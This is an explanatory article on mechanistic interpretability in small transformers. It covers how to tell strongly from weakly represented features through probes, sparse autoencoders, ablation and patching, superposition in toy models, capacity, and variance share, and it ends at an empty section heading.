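# How to tell strongly from weakly represented features in small transformers

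## Features, directions and what "strongly represented" can mean

Much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour, concerns features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French" or "two brackets are open", whose value the network may encode in its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers commonly say that a network represents one feature strongly and another weakly. "Strongly" can mean that the feature's activation is large, that the feature occurs often, that a second model can predict it accurately from the activations, that removing it changes the output a lot, or that the network's weights give it a large role. These measures often give different results for the same feature in the same network.

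### Tokens, components and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position in a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes its inner workings in a way that later research on small models has largely kept. An embedding matrix first turns each token into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019). Every later component takes a linear projection of the current vectors, computes something from it and adds the result back. The running sum at each position is called the residual stream. An unembedding matrix turns the final sum into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the network converts the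 logits into probabilities.

The components that add to the residual stream are attention heads and the neurons in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). An attention head moves information between positions. It compares the current position with itself and the earlier ones to give each a weight, then adds the weighted sum of their linearly transformed residual streams to the current one. A neuron works at a single position. It takes the inner product of the residual stream with its input weights, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds its output weights multiplied by the result. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

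Whatever a component adds stays in the sum until a later one cancels it, so a component in the last layer can pick up directly what one in the first layer wrote. Single coordinates of the residual stream have no special standing, though. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Researchers therefore look for features along directions, and write the residual stream x at one position as

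x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + r

where d₁ is a vector of length one that stays the same for all inputs, f₁ is the coefficient that the feature takes on this input, and r is whatever the listed features leave over. A neuron with input weights u receives f₁(u·d₁) from the feature. A small coefficient can thus have a large effect on a neuron whose weights along that direction are large. If the directions stand at right angles, a reading along one of them leaves the other features out; if they overlap, as some must once features outnumber dimensions, each leaks into the readings of the others.

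The formula is a working assumption. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. The usual counterexample is days and months. Engels and co-authors, cited in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), found them arranged in circles, each of which needs a plane rather than a line.

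### Probes, autoencoders, ablation and patching

A linear probe is a linear model trained on labelled examples to predict a feature's value from the activations of a frozen network. Its accuracy on new inputs measures how well a linear model can recover the value from those activations, but does not show that any component of the network uses the value.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It has one wide hidden layer. Each hidden unit, or latent, has a fixed direction and a coefficient that varies with the input, and researchers guess at its meaning from the inputs on which the coefficient is large. The latents may not match the features that the original network uses.

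Ablation replaces an activation, or the part of it along one direction, with an uninformative value, such as zero, the mean or a value from another input, and then runs the rest of the network. The ablation effect is the resulting change in loss, accuracy or a logit.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input, the donor, into a run on another. If the output moves towards the donor's answer, the copied activation carries something that the network uses at that point. Patching has the advantage of inserting a value the network itself produced, whereas an ablation can put the network in a state that no real input would cause.

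### Small models as test beds

Nobody has a list of the features that a large language model ought to contain, so a researcher who fails to find one cannot tell whether the model lacks it or the tool missed it. Training a small transformer from scratch on an artificial task removes much of that doubt. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained ten-layer transformers to extract digits. Given a number N, a base B and a position D, the model must output the coefficient of B^D in the base-B expansion of N, which is ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B. Every intermediate quantity in that formula has a known value on every input. Board games also provide known values, since the moves determine the board. In a chess-playing transformer that Shi and colleagues discuss, the best sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents pick out properties of the board, while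 linear probes on the same model scored 0.98. The model therefore had information that the SAEs largely failed to isolate.

Small size also makes the weights readable. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. They could multiply out the one-layer model's matrices into a sum of separate paths from input token to output logit, each of which amounts to a table that a person can read.

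Training also takes little compute, so researchers can repeat it from many random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, averaged over 10 to 128 runs in their main comparisons. Results can vary widely between seeds. When Darade and Thorat patched information about D into the output positions at one layer, three models that differed only in their seed gave the donor's answer 81%, 79% and 43% of the time.

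"Small" here covers transformers from one layer up to about the size of GPT-2 small or Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. The largest of these are trained on ordinary text and have no known list of true features, though their weights can still be inspected. Results may not carry over to larger models. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which ablating a single neuron that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

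### One word for three quantities

Barez and colleagues use "strength" for a feature's coefficient on a given input, which they estimate by projecting the activation onto the feature's direction. The same survey also recommends probes for "comparing encoding strength across layers", where strength has to mean how well a probe reads the feature. Lampinen and colleagues use the word for the share of the variance in the activations that the feature's value predicts. None of these measures how much the output depends on the feature, which is probably what most people mean when they call a feature strong. It is better to ask separately how much of the activation the feature accounts for, how easily a probe can recover its value, and how much the output depends on it.

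A small calculation shows how different meanings of "strongly represented" can give different answers. Suppose a residual stream carries two independent features along perpendicular directions. The feature "the text is in French" has a coefficient of +3 when true and −3 when false, and "a bracket is open" has a coefficient of +0.5 when true and −0.5 when false. Each is true half the time, and everything else in the activation has a total variance of 0.75. The French feature then contributes 9 of the total variance of 10, and the bracket feature contributes 0.25.

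Suppose the remaining variance is spread evenly over 75 directions, including the two feature directions. Each direction then has noise with a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. A probe that checks the sign of the activation along the bracket direction has a margin of five standard deviations, so with Gaussian noise it errs about three times in ten million. Finally, suppose a neuron reads the stream with a weight of 1 along the French direction and 6 along the bracket direction.

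| | "The text is in French" | "A bracket is open" |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | ±3 | ±0.5 |
| Share of total variance | 90% | 2.5% |
| Share of the feature's own variance that the best linear readout recovers (R²) | 0.999 | 0.96 |
| Weight in the neuron | 1 | 6 |
| Contribution to the neuron's input | ±3 | ±3 |

By variance the French feature is 36 times the stronger. A probe reads both almost perfectly, and the neuron receives the same amount from each. (The larger weight has a cost, since it multiplies the noise by six as well.)

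Each answer can also change while the others stay the same. If all the leftover variance fell along the bracket direction, the bracket feature would keep its 2.5% share, but the sign would be right only about 72% of the time. If the neuron's weight along the French direction were zero, and no other component read that direction, removing the French feature would not change the output, even though the feature would still account for 90% of the variance and any well-trained probe would detect it.

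Measures of a feature's strength also disagree in trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues trained a four-layer MLP with 32 binary inputs to report an easy feature, the value of one input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four others is odd. It reported both perfectly on held-out data, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. When they pushed the activations along each feature's direction, flipping the network's answer took a much smaller push for the hard feature than for the easy one. Similarly, in the example above, flipping the bracket feature takes a shift of 1, while flipping the French feature takes a shift of 6.

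A direction can also have high variance but little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE, trained only to reconstruct activations, that had 593 latents in a cluster around one high-variance direction. Replacing the value along that direction with one from another input, at every position after the first token, barely changed the output. An SAE whose training also took the model's output into account had two latents in the same cluster.

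The digit task shows that a probe can recover a value from a position even when the output positions do not read that value from there. Darade and Thorat's models answered 99.83% of held-out questions correctly, and probes at the position that holds D recovered the quotient N/B^D with an R² of 0.96. To test whether the output positions get the quotient from that position, the researchers replaced everything the output positions read from it with the values from a donor run. When the donor differed only in N, or only in B, no answers changed. When it differed only in D, 99.84% of answers switched to the donor's. The quotient depends on all three numbers, so this route carries D and not the quotient. The model may still combine the numbers elsewhere, and a wider search of the circuit suggested that it does so late, at the output positions themselves. Probes could also recover much of the intermediate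 arithmetic from the same networks before training, which is a reason to distrust a high probe score without a baseline.

Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a similar gap between what probes can decode about nesting depth and what the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse in transformers trained to count objects in images, where probes recover little about the count from some middle-layer tokens, yet patching those tokens flips the prediction.

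### Six levels of claim

Such results bear on different questions, so Shi and colleagues sort claims about a feature into six levels by the evidence each level requires.

| Level | What a researcher has to show |
|---|---|
| L1, representation | The feature is statistically encoded: some decoder predicts its value from the activation better than a predictor that never sees the activation |
| L2, accessibility | A decoder of a stated class recovers the value to within a stated error |
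| L3, identification | A method recovers the feature's direction itself from samples of activations, up to order, sign and scale |
| L4, functional substitution | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the activation |
| L5, causal deployment | Intervening on the feature moves behaviour through the claimed pathway |
| L6, mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts counterfactuals, inside the network and in its behaviour, that it was not fitted to |

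The levels can be met out of order. A decoder can recover a feature's values even if nobody has found the true directions, and a reconstruction can preserve behaviour while computing it differently. Shi and colleagues report a synthetic test in which activations were built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the known directions had a close match in the learned dictionary.

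A feature's share of variance reaches L1. If the feature's value predicts part of the activation on new inputs, the two are statistically linked, but the bracket example shows that the share alone does not determine how well the value can be read back from the activation. Activation magnitude reaches L1 at most, and only with evidence that the coefficient tracks the property in question. Firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a feature's coefficient exceeds a threshold, reaches no level by itself because it does not show what the feature represents.

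Probe accuracy tests L1 and L2, but only for the class of probe used, so a low score from a linear probe does not prove that a feature is absent. Shi and colleagues describe a case with two rare features stored at opposite ends of a single axis. The best linear readout never explains more than half the variance of either feature, while a readout with a ReLU explains nearly all of it.

An ablation effect can reach L5 if the intervention isolates the feature and the pathway in question. A rise in loss after removing a whole layer shows that the layer matters, but it is little evidence about any one feature in it. The digit experiment comes much closer because it changed one number at a time along one route, so it could rule out a pathway that the probes had made plausible.

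In a toy model whose feature directions are explicit parameters, a researcher can look the directions up, which answers the question behind L3 without any recovery method. In a trained language model, the weights show what a component would receive if a feature were present, but not how often the feature is present or whether other components cancel the effect. A researcher can still use the weights to make predictions before running the model, for example that removing a feature will lower a particular logit by a particular amount. If an explanation's predictions are repeatedly correct for interventions that weren't used to build it, that is evidence at L6.

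## How importance and sparsity decide which features get their own direction

A residual stream of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles, but a text probably has far more properties that would help predict the next token. Training can leave a feature out, store it along a direction that overlaps with others, or give it a direction of its own. Researchers call storing more features than there are dimensions superposition, and they call the leakage between overlapping directions interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a network small enough to show what decides between these outcomes. The outcome depends mainly on how much an error in the feature raises the loss (its importance) and how often the feature is absent (its sparsity).

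### The toy model

The network's input is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, rather than tokens, and it has no attention heads. Each number is the value of one feature, so the features are known in advance. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the feature's sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The features vary independently, and in most of the experiments they all have the same sparsity. The researchers also assign each feature an importance Iᵢ, representing how much a real task would depend on it.

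The network first compresses the n numbers into m, where m is smaller than n:

h = Wx

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, and h is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ. This has the same form as the residual stream formula given earlier, except that nothing is left over and a direction can have any length. The network then tries to recover the input from h:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

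Entry i of Wᵀh is the inner product of h with Wᵢ, so the network reads each feature along the direction on which it wrote it. The bias b adds a constant to each reading. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, averaged over inputs:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

An error in a feature of importance 1 costs ten times as much as an equal error in a feature of importance 0.1.

When a feature has no direction, the bias supplies the feature's average value, which is the best constant guess. A slightly negative bias on a stored feature removes small false readings but also makes the true ones a little too small.

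### When overlap pays

If the ReLU is taken away, the network is linear, and training reduces something close to this sum, which Elhage and colleagues adapted from earlier work on linear networks:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand part is the feature benefit, which falls to zero as a feature's vector approaches length 1. The right-hand part is the interference, which penalizes every pair of directions that overlap. In a linear network, the benefit of representing an extra feature never exceeds the penalty for its overlaps, so the best solution gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest, whatever the sparsity.

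The ReLU removes some of the interference between features. Suppose only feature i is present, with value 1. The reading of another feature j before the ReLU is then Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ. If that number is negative, the ReLU turns it into zero, the correct value, since feature j is absent. Two directions that point away from each other therefore cause no error when only one of the features is present, and a negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap.

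Errors remain on inputs where several features are present at once, and sparsity makes such inputs rare. With 20 independent features, two or more are present on 26% of inputs if the sparsity is 0.95, but on only 1.7% if it is 0.99.

### Dropped, shared or dedicated

In their first main experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 20 features in 5 dimensions, with importances of 0.7ⁱ. The sixth feature was about a sixth as important as the first, and the twentieth about a thousandth. For each feature, they recorded the length of its vector, which was near 1 if the feature was stored and near 0 if it was dropped, and how much the other features' vectors overlapped with its direction.

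With no sparsity, the ReLU network represented the five most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other fifteen. The linear network did the same at every sparsity. As sparsity rose, the ReLU network stored more features by arranging them in opposite pairs, in which one vector is the negative of the other. The less important features shared dimensions first, while the most important still had their own. At the highest sparsities, every stored feature shared a dimension with others. The pattern was much the same with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

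So many things change at once in these networks that the boundaries are hard to see, so the researchers reduced the problem to two features in one dimension. They fixed the original feature's importance at 1 and varied the extra feature's importance from 0.1 to 10. They also varied the probability that each feature is present, from 1 down to 0.01. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the others. They also calculated the loss of three hand-written solutions: W = [1, 0], which drops the extra feature; W = [0, 1], which drops the original one; and W = [1, −1], which stores both in opposite directions.

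The phase diagram, named after the maps physicists draw for ice, water and steam, shows which outcome occurs at each combination of importance and sparsity. It has sharp borders in both versions. In the hand-written version, each solution's loss changes smoothly with importance and sparsity, but two of the losses cross at a border, so the best weights jump from one solution to another. A slight change in importance can therefore take a feature near a border from no representation to a full-length vector.

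In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact solutions for this case without biases. He found that the best weights sometimes shift gradually from one solution to another, which explains why the diagram from real training is blurred near the point where the three regions meet. He also found a fourth outcome, in which both features get the same weight, about 0.71. This can be the best solution when both features are common and important, but the network then represents only that a feature is present, not which one.

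### Two features in one dimension, worked out

A simpler version of this case can be worked through in a few lines of algebra. Let feature A have importance 1 and feature B have importance I, where I is at most 1. Each feature is independently present with probability p, and has the value 1 when present.

If the network gives the dimension to A and reads B as zero, it is wrong about B whenever B is present. The expected loss is Ip. If it stores the two as opposites, then h = A − B, and it can read A as ReLU(h) and B as ReLU(−h). Both readings are correct when one feature is present and when neither is. When both are present they cancel, h is zero, and the network reads both as absent. This costs 1 + I and happens with probability p², so the expected loss is (1 + I)p². Sharing is the better choice when

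(1 + I)p² < Ip, or p < I/(1 + I)

| Importance of B | Sharing wins below | Loss at p = 0.05: drop B / share | Loss at p = 0.2: drop B / share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | p = 0.091 | 0.005 / 0.00275 | 0.02 / 0.044 |
| 1 | p = 0.5 | 0.05 / 0.005 | 0.2 / 0.08 |

At p = 0.2, A is the only feature represented in the dimension if B is a tenth as important, but the two share it if they are equally important. Whether a feature gets its own direction therefore depends on the importance of the other features as well as its own.

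The thresholds depend on the assumptions. Shi and colleagues, who analyze the case of equal importance, point out that guessing the average for a dropped feature is better than guessing zero. This lowers the loss from dropping B to Ip(1 − p) and the threshold to I/(1 + 2I), which is 0.083 for I = 0.1 and 0.33 for I = 1. If the features instead have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the trained networks, two features that are present together only partly cancel. With the average still as the guess, the threshold then rises to 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 and 0.57 for the same values of I.

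All the loss from sharing comes from inputs on which both features are present, so correlation matters as much as sparsity. Two features that never occur together can share a dimension without any loss. If two features always occur together, sharing produces a loss of (1 + I)p, which is more than the loss from dropping B. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained put features that occur together at right angles where there was room, and mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. Where there wasn't enough room, correlated features could also merge. With three correlated pairs and two dimensions, networks trained on fairly common features stored one direction for each pair, which kept the sum of the two features and lost the difference. A researcher who looks for either feature alone in such a network will find a direction that responds to it, even though the network doesn't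 represent that feature separately.

If A and B occur at different rates, dropping B gives a loss of I·p(B), and sharing gives a loss of (1 + I)·p(A)·p(B). Both are proportional to p(B), so sharing beats dropping B whenever p(A) is below I/(1 + I), however rare B is. This holds only for opposite pairs. In a pentagon of five features in two dimensions, neighbouring vectors overlap positively, so an active feature can cause a false reading of its neighbour however rare that neighbour is. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with each feature present 5% of the time, then varied how often one of them occurred. When that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched from a pentagon to two opposite pairs that left it out. Sparsity across all features therefore encourages sharing, but a feature much rarer than its competitors is more likely not to be represented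 at all.

### Vector length and capacity

The theory supplies two measures of how strongly a network represents a feature. One is the length of the feature's vector, |Wᵢ|. The other takes account of overlap:

Cᵢ = |Wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. Elhage and colleagues introduced this quantity as "dimensionality". *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls it capacity, the fraction of a dimension that a feature uses. It lies between 0 and 1, and by convention a vector of length zero has a capacity of 0.

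In a pair of opposite unit vectors, each has an inner product of 1 with itself and −1 with the other. The squares add up to 2, so each vector's capacity is 1/2. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, each has an inner product of 0.309 with its two neighbours and −0.809 with the other two. The squares add up to 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each vector's capacity is 1/2.5, or 2/5. Capacities can never add up to more than the number of dimensions, and both arrangements reach that limit, with totals of 1 for the pair in one dimension and 2 for the pentagon in two.

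A vector of length 0.1 at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, the highest possible, although it is only a tenth as long as the vector of a normally stored feature. The fourth power of its length is 0.0001, and so is the sum of its squared overlaps, since only its product with itself is nonzero. The toy network's reading of such a feature contains no interference but is a hundred times too small. A component with larger input weights could restore its size, but in a network with noise, the feature might be unreadable.

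Scherlis and colleagues show that, for independent features of equal variance, a feature's capacity equals the squared correlation between its value and the linear readout along its direction, which is the share of the feature's variance that the readout recovers. Each feature in the opposite pair has a capacity of 1/2, so a linear readout recovers half of its variance, no matter how rare the features are.

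### How training divides the capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total divided among features. Training should give a feature more capacity as long as the increase reduces the loss more than it would for another feature. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions therefore have the same marginal benefit, λ. A feature whose marginal benefit is still above λ at full capacity gets its own dimension, and one whose marginal benefit is below λ even at zero capacity gets no capacity. If the marginal benefit rises as a feature gains capacity, partial allocations are unstable, and every feature ends up with either a full dimension or none.

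The problem can be solved exactly for a different toy network, which computes the weighted sum of the squares of all the features using fewer squaring units than there are features. The weight vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Whether it helps for features to share directions depends on the kurtosis k of their values, which for features with an average of zero is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance. Rare features have a high kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p, and its values when present are spread uniformly over a range centered on zero, then k = 1.8/p.

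If k is 3 or less, which in this case means that features are present at least 60% of the time, the most important features fill the available dimensions and the others get nothing. Above 3, a feature gets no capacity if its importance is below 2λ/(k − 1) and a full dimension if it is above λ. In between it gets

Cᵢ = ((k − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3)

For features present half the time, k is 3.6, and only those with importances between 0.77λ and λ share. For features present 5% of the time, k is 36 and the range runs from 0.057λ to λ. Here is what features of different importance get in that case, with λ set to 1:

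| Importance | Capacity | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

λ depends on the number of dimensions and on all the other features. If the network becomes wider, λ falls, and features that shared a dimension can each get their own.

Among features that share dimensions, squared length rises in proportion to capacity, so the two measures rank them in the same order. Once capacity reaches 1, only length keeps growing. But longer vectors don't always mark more important features. Length grows here because the task requires the network to multiply each squared feature by its importance. In the reconstruction network, a feature with its own dimension has a length of about 1 whether its importance is 1 or 100.

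Both toy networks tend to drop very unimportant features, but they differ in how they represent very important ones. In the quadratic network, the change from shared to dedicated directions is gradual when k is above 3. When Scherlis and colleagues trained the reconstruction network of *Toy Models of Superposition* for comparison, they found a large region where a feature's capacity stayed near 1/2, as in an opposite pair. With six features in three dimensions, a feature's capacity could stay near 1/2 even when the feature was orders of magnitude more important than any other. High importance therefore makes a dedicated direction more likely but does not guarantee one.

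### Does training use the whole budget?

The proportionality between squared length and capacity follows from a more general result by Scherlis and colleagues. They proved that if the capacities add up to the full number of dimensions, the features fall into groups that do not overlap, and within each group capacity is squared length divided by a constant. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) derive the same result from the eigenvectors of WWᵀ and identify the constant as the group's shared eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is 3/2 for three unit vectors in a triangle and 2 for an opposite pair, so features of the same length have a capacity of 2/3 in the triangle and 1/2 in the pair. Length can therefore be used to compare the capacities of features within a group, but not across groups.

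To test whether training reaches the limit, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 reconstruction networks with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. The capacities added up to approximately the number of dimensions throughout, though the shortfall was slightly larger at high sparsity, where a few features spread over several groups. They have so far verified this only in toy models.

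In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the reconstruction network to store 32 features in 8 dimensions, with a sparsity of 0.95 and importances of 0.9ⁱ. The network stored the 22 most important features and dropped the other 10. The cutoff was at about a tenth of the top feature's importance. At p = 0.05, the two-feature formula p < I/(1 + I) gives a lower cutoff, near a twentieth. The actual cutoff is probably higher because nearly three features already share each dimension.

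Bal also found that too little training can look like superposition. In networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where each feature could have its own dimension, many of the sparsest features still seemed to share after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own. A feature present on 1% of inputs produces a useful training signal only on those inputs, so its direction takes longer to settle. A researcher has to check that training has finished before concluding that competition from other features has kept a rare feature from getting its own dimension.

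### Unequal frequencies and the effect of weight decay

Some words and concepts occur far more often than others. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, built this into the toy model by making each feature's probability of being present fall as a power of its rank, as word frequencies roughly do. They weighted all errors equally in the loss, so frequency took the place of importance. Errors in a common feature add more to the average loss because they happen more often.

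Liu and colleagues then changed the training procedure while keeping the data the same. With weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, the vector lengths clustered near 0 and near 1. The frequent features had lengths near 1, and the network had dropped most of the others. The researchers call this weak superposition. When they reversed the setting, so that each step pulled every vector towards length 1, nearly all the features kept a vector, which they call strong superposition. The lengths again formed two clusters, one above 1 for the most frequent features and one below 1 for the rarer ones.

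"Weak" and "strong" superposition describe the whole network, according to how many features it stores. The same paper calls an individual feature "strongly represented" if its vector is longer than 1, so a network in strong superposition can still have many weakly represented features. In a network with m dimensions, roughly m²/2 features were strongly represented, up to the total number of features. For 20 dimensions and 1,000 features, that would be about 200, ten times as many as could each have their own dimension. The strongly represented features had nearly perpendicular directions, with an average squared overlap of about 1/m, while the shorter vectors overlapped more.

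The dividing line falls at length 1 partly because the modified training step pulls all vectors towards that length. The experiment still shows that importance and sparsity alone do not decide which features get their own direction. A rare feature that disappears under one training setting can remain under another, even when the data is identical.

To compare the toy model with language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as the feature's direction. In four families of open models, the average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m. This is compatible with strong superposition, but random directions would give the same average. Tokens are also a poor substitute for features such as "the text is in French", which the model must compute from many tokens and which have no row in the unembedding matrix.

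### What is missing in a trained transformer

For a transformer trained on text, the features, their sparsity, their importance and their directions are all unknown. Counting how often a proposed feature fires requires first deciding how to detect it. Elhage and colleagues list how to estimate importance and sparsity in real models among their open questions. They expect superposition to carry over to larger networks, but are much less confident that the pentagons and other regular shapes will.

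Importance is the hardest property to carry over from the toy model to a language model. In the toy loss, it is one fixed number per feature. A language model's loss depends on the next token, so a feature's value varies with the text, what the other features already reveal, and what later layers can compute from it. If two features carry nearly the same information, each may add little once the model has the other.

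Calculating a feature's capacity requires a complete list of features, because the denominator sums over all of them. Omitting an overlapping feature makes the estimate too high. For example, if a researcher finds only one member of an opposite pair, the formula gives it a capacity of 1 instead of 1/2. Splitting one real feature into two nearly identical ones, as a sparse autoencoder may do, makes the estimate too low.

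The length of a feature's vector depends on how the feature's values are scaled, because an activation contains only the product of the two. Doubling the vector and halving the value leaves the activation unchanged. Every feature in the toy model ranges from 0 to 1, which fixes the scale. A researcher can do the same for a yes-or-no property such as "a bracket is open", and the length is then the distance the activation moves when the property becomes true. A direction found without labels has no natural scale, so the researcher can only measure the size of its coefficient on actual inputs. The toy network also has to read each feature along the same direction it wrote it, whereas a transformer's heads and neurons have their own input weights.

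Superposition also limits linear probes, which may seem to avoid these gaps because they do not need the other features' directions. In the two-feature example, where h = A − B, the best linear estimate of A's value is p + h/2. This estimate rises by only half the correct amount when A is present and falls by the same amount when B is present, even though A has not changed, so it never recovers more than half of A's variance. Shi and colleagues calculate that the ReLU reading recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 95% at p = 0.05 and 99% at p = 0.01. The linear score therefore stays low even as the features become rarer and the network's own reading improves.

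The limit extends to any number of features. The proof by Ivanov and colleagues uses the leverage score. For independent features of equal variance, this score equals the share of a feature's variance that the best linear probe recovers. These shares add up to at most the number of dimensions, so if a network stores 400 such features in 30 dimensions, linear probes recover at most 7.5% of the variance on average, even if a nonlinear readout recovers more.

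This ceiling applies to probes that estimate a feature's value. A probe that only classifies a feature as present or absent can use a threshold, which is a nonlinear step. In the two-feature example, a classifier that labels A as present whenever h is above 1/2 is wrong only when both features are present. At p = 0.05, that happens on 0.25% of inputs, while a classifier that always labels A as absent is wrong on 5%.

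## Activation magnitude and share of variance

One way to compare two features is by size, meaning how far each moves the activation. A researcher who knows a feature's value on every input can measure this without training a probe or changing anything in the network. Many standard tools also favour large features, whether or not their users intend it.

### Measures of size

The basic quantity is the coefficient f from the residual stream formula. If the feature's direction d is perpendicular to the others, f is the inner product x·d, up to a constant. The scale of the activations is arbitrary, so coefficients are not comparable across models.

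The size of a yes-or-no feature that is independent of the others is the length of the difference vector Δ, which is the average activation on inputs with the feature minus the average on inputs without it. For an SAE latent, the corresponding measure is the mean coefficient over the tokens where the latent is active. Averaging over all tokens would mix size with frequency. For example, a latent active on 1% of tokens with a coefficient of 10 would have the same average as one active on every token with a coefficient of 0.1.

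How strongly a feature reaches later components depends on its size relative to the whole residual stream. A normalization layer rescales the stream before each attention or MLP layer reads it. In GPT-2 small, this layer subtracts the mean of the 768 coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. If the mean is near zero, that amounts to dividing by the vector's length and multiplying by √768, or about 27.7. A coefficient of 3 therefore becomes about 1.4 in a residual stream of length 60, but 0.03 in one of length 3,000. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that normalization also scales gradients by 1/rms(x), where rms(x) is the root mean square of the coordinates, so small changes shrink in the same way. Before comparing coefficients across positions or layers, a researcher should divide each by the length of the residual stream there.

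Variance share measures size over a whole set of inputs. Lampinen and colleagues define it through a linear regression that predicts the activation from the feature's value:

R² = 1 − E|x − x̂|² / E|x − x̄|²

Here x̂ is the predicted activation, x̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over inputs. The regression is fitted on one set of inputs and R² is calculated on another, so a feature that predicts nothing can score slightly below zero. A probe instead predicts the feature from the activation, and its R² can be very different, as it was for the bracket feature in the earlier two-feature example.

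For a yes-or-no feature that is present with probability p, in activations with total variance V, the formula becomes

share = p(1 − p)|Δ|² / V

Frequency therefore affects the share even when size does not change. A feature present on 10% of inputs has 36% of the variance of an equally large feature present on half of them, and one present on 1% has 4%. The share also depends on V, so it falls if something else in the activation becomes more variable. The calculation subtracts the average activation, so a large component that never changes has a share of zero.

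### Equal roles, unequal variance

If variance share measured how much a network uses a feature, features with equal roles would have equal shares. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training networks to output several independent features separately. Each feature, once computed, is used only to determine its own output, so the features have equal roles.

Their simplest network is the four-layer MLP described earlier, with an easy feature (one input) and a hard one (whether four inputs have an odd sum). A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%.

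The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards. It grew especially quickly while the network was learning the hard feature. Even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

Principal component analysis, a common way to simplify activations, finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much variance they hold. With only the top two components kept, the network's outputs were still perfect for the easy feature but no better than chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature recovered only when at least four components were kept. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature ranked lower, falling from the third component with one easy feature to the sixth with four.

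Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest seems to come from the many ways to compute a nonlinear feature. A network might first count how many of the four inputs are on. Some of the resulting variance depends on the count but not on whether the count is odd, so the regression leaves it out of the hard feature's share. To include these intermediate results, the researchers ran the regression on all 16 patterns that the four inputs can form. This alone left a large gap, but when they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature had the slightly larger share.

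Lampinen and colleagues also tested frequency, using two easy and two hard features, with one of each pair present in 50% of the data and the other in 10%. The network learned all four perfectly, but the rarer feature in each pair had less variance. They suggest that common features get more training updates and so are learned earlier. That may be true, but the test data had the same frequencies as the training data, so the factor p(1 − p) would have reduced the rare features' variance to 36% of the common ones' even if the network had moved the activation equally far for both. Comparing the lengths of Δ would separate the two effects.

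Easy features often account for more variance than hard ones, but not always. The gap was larger in deeper MLPs. In MLPs trained with the Adam optimizer and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance. In some image networks, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although the networks learned colour first. A researcher therefore cannot correct for the bias by adjusting each share for the feature's complexity.

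### Rankings that change within a transformer

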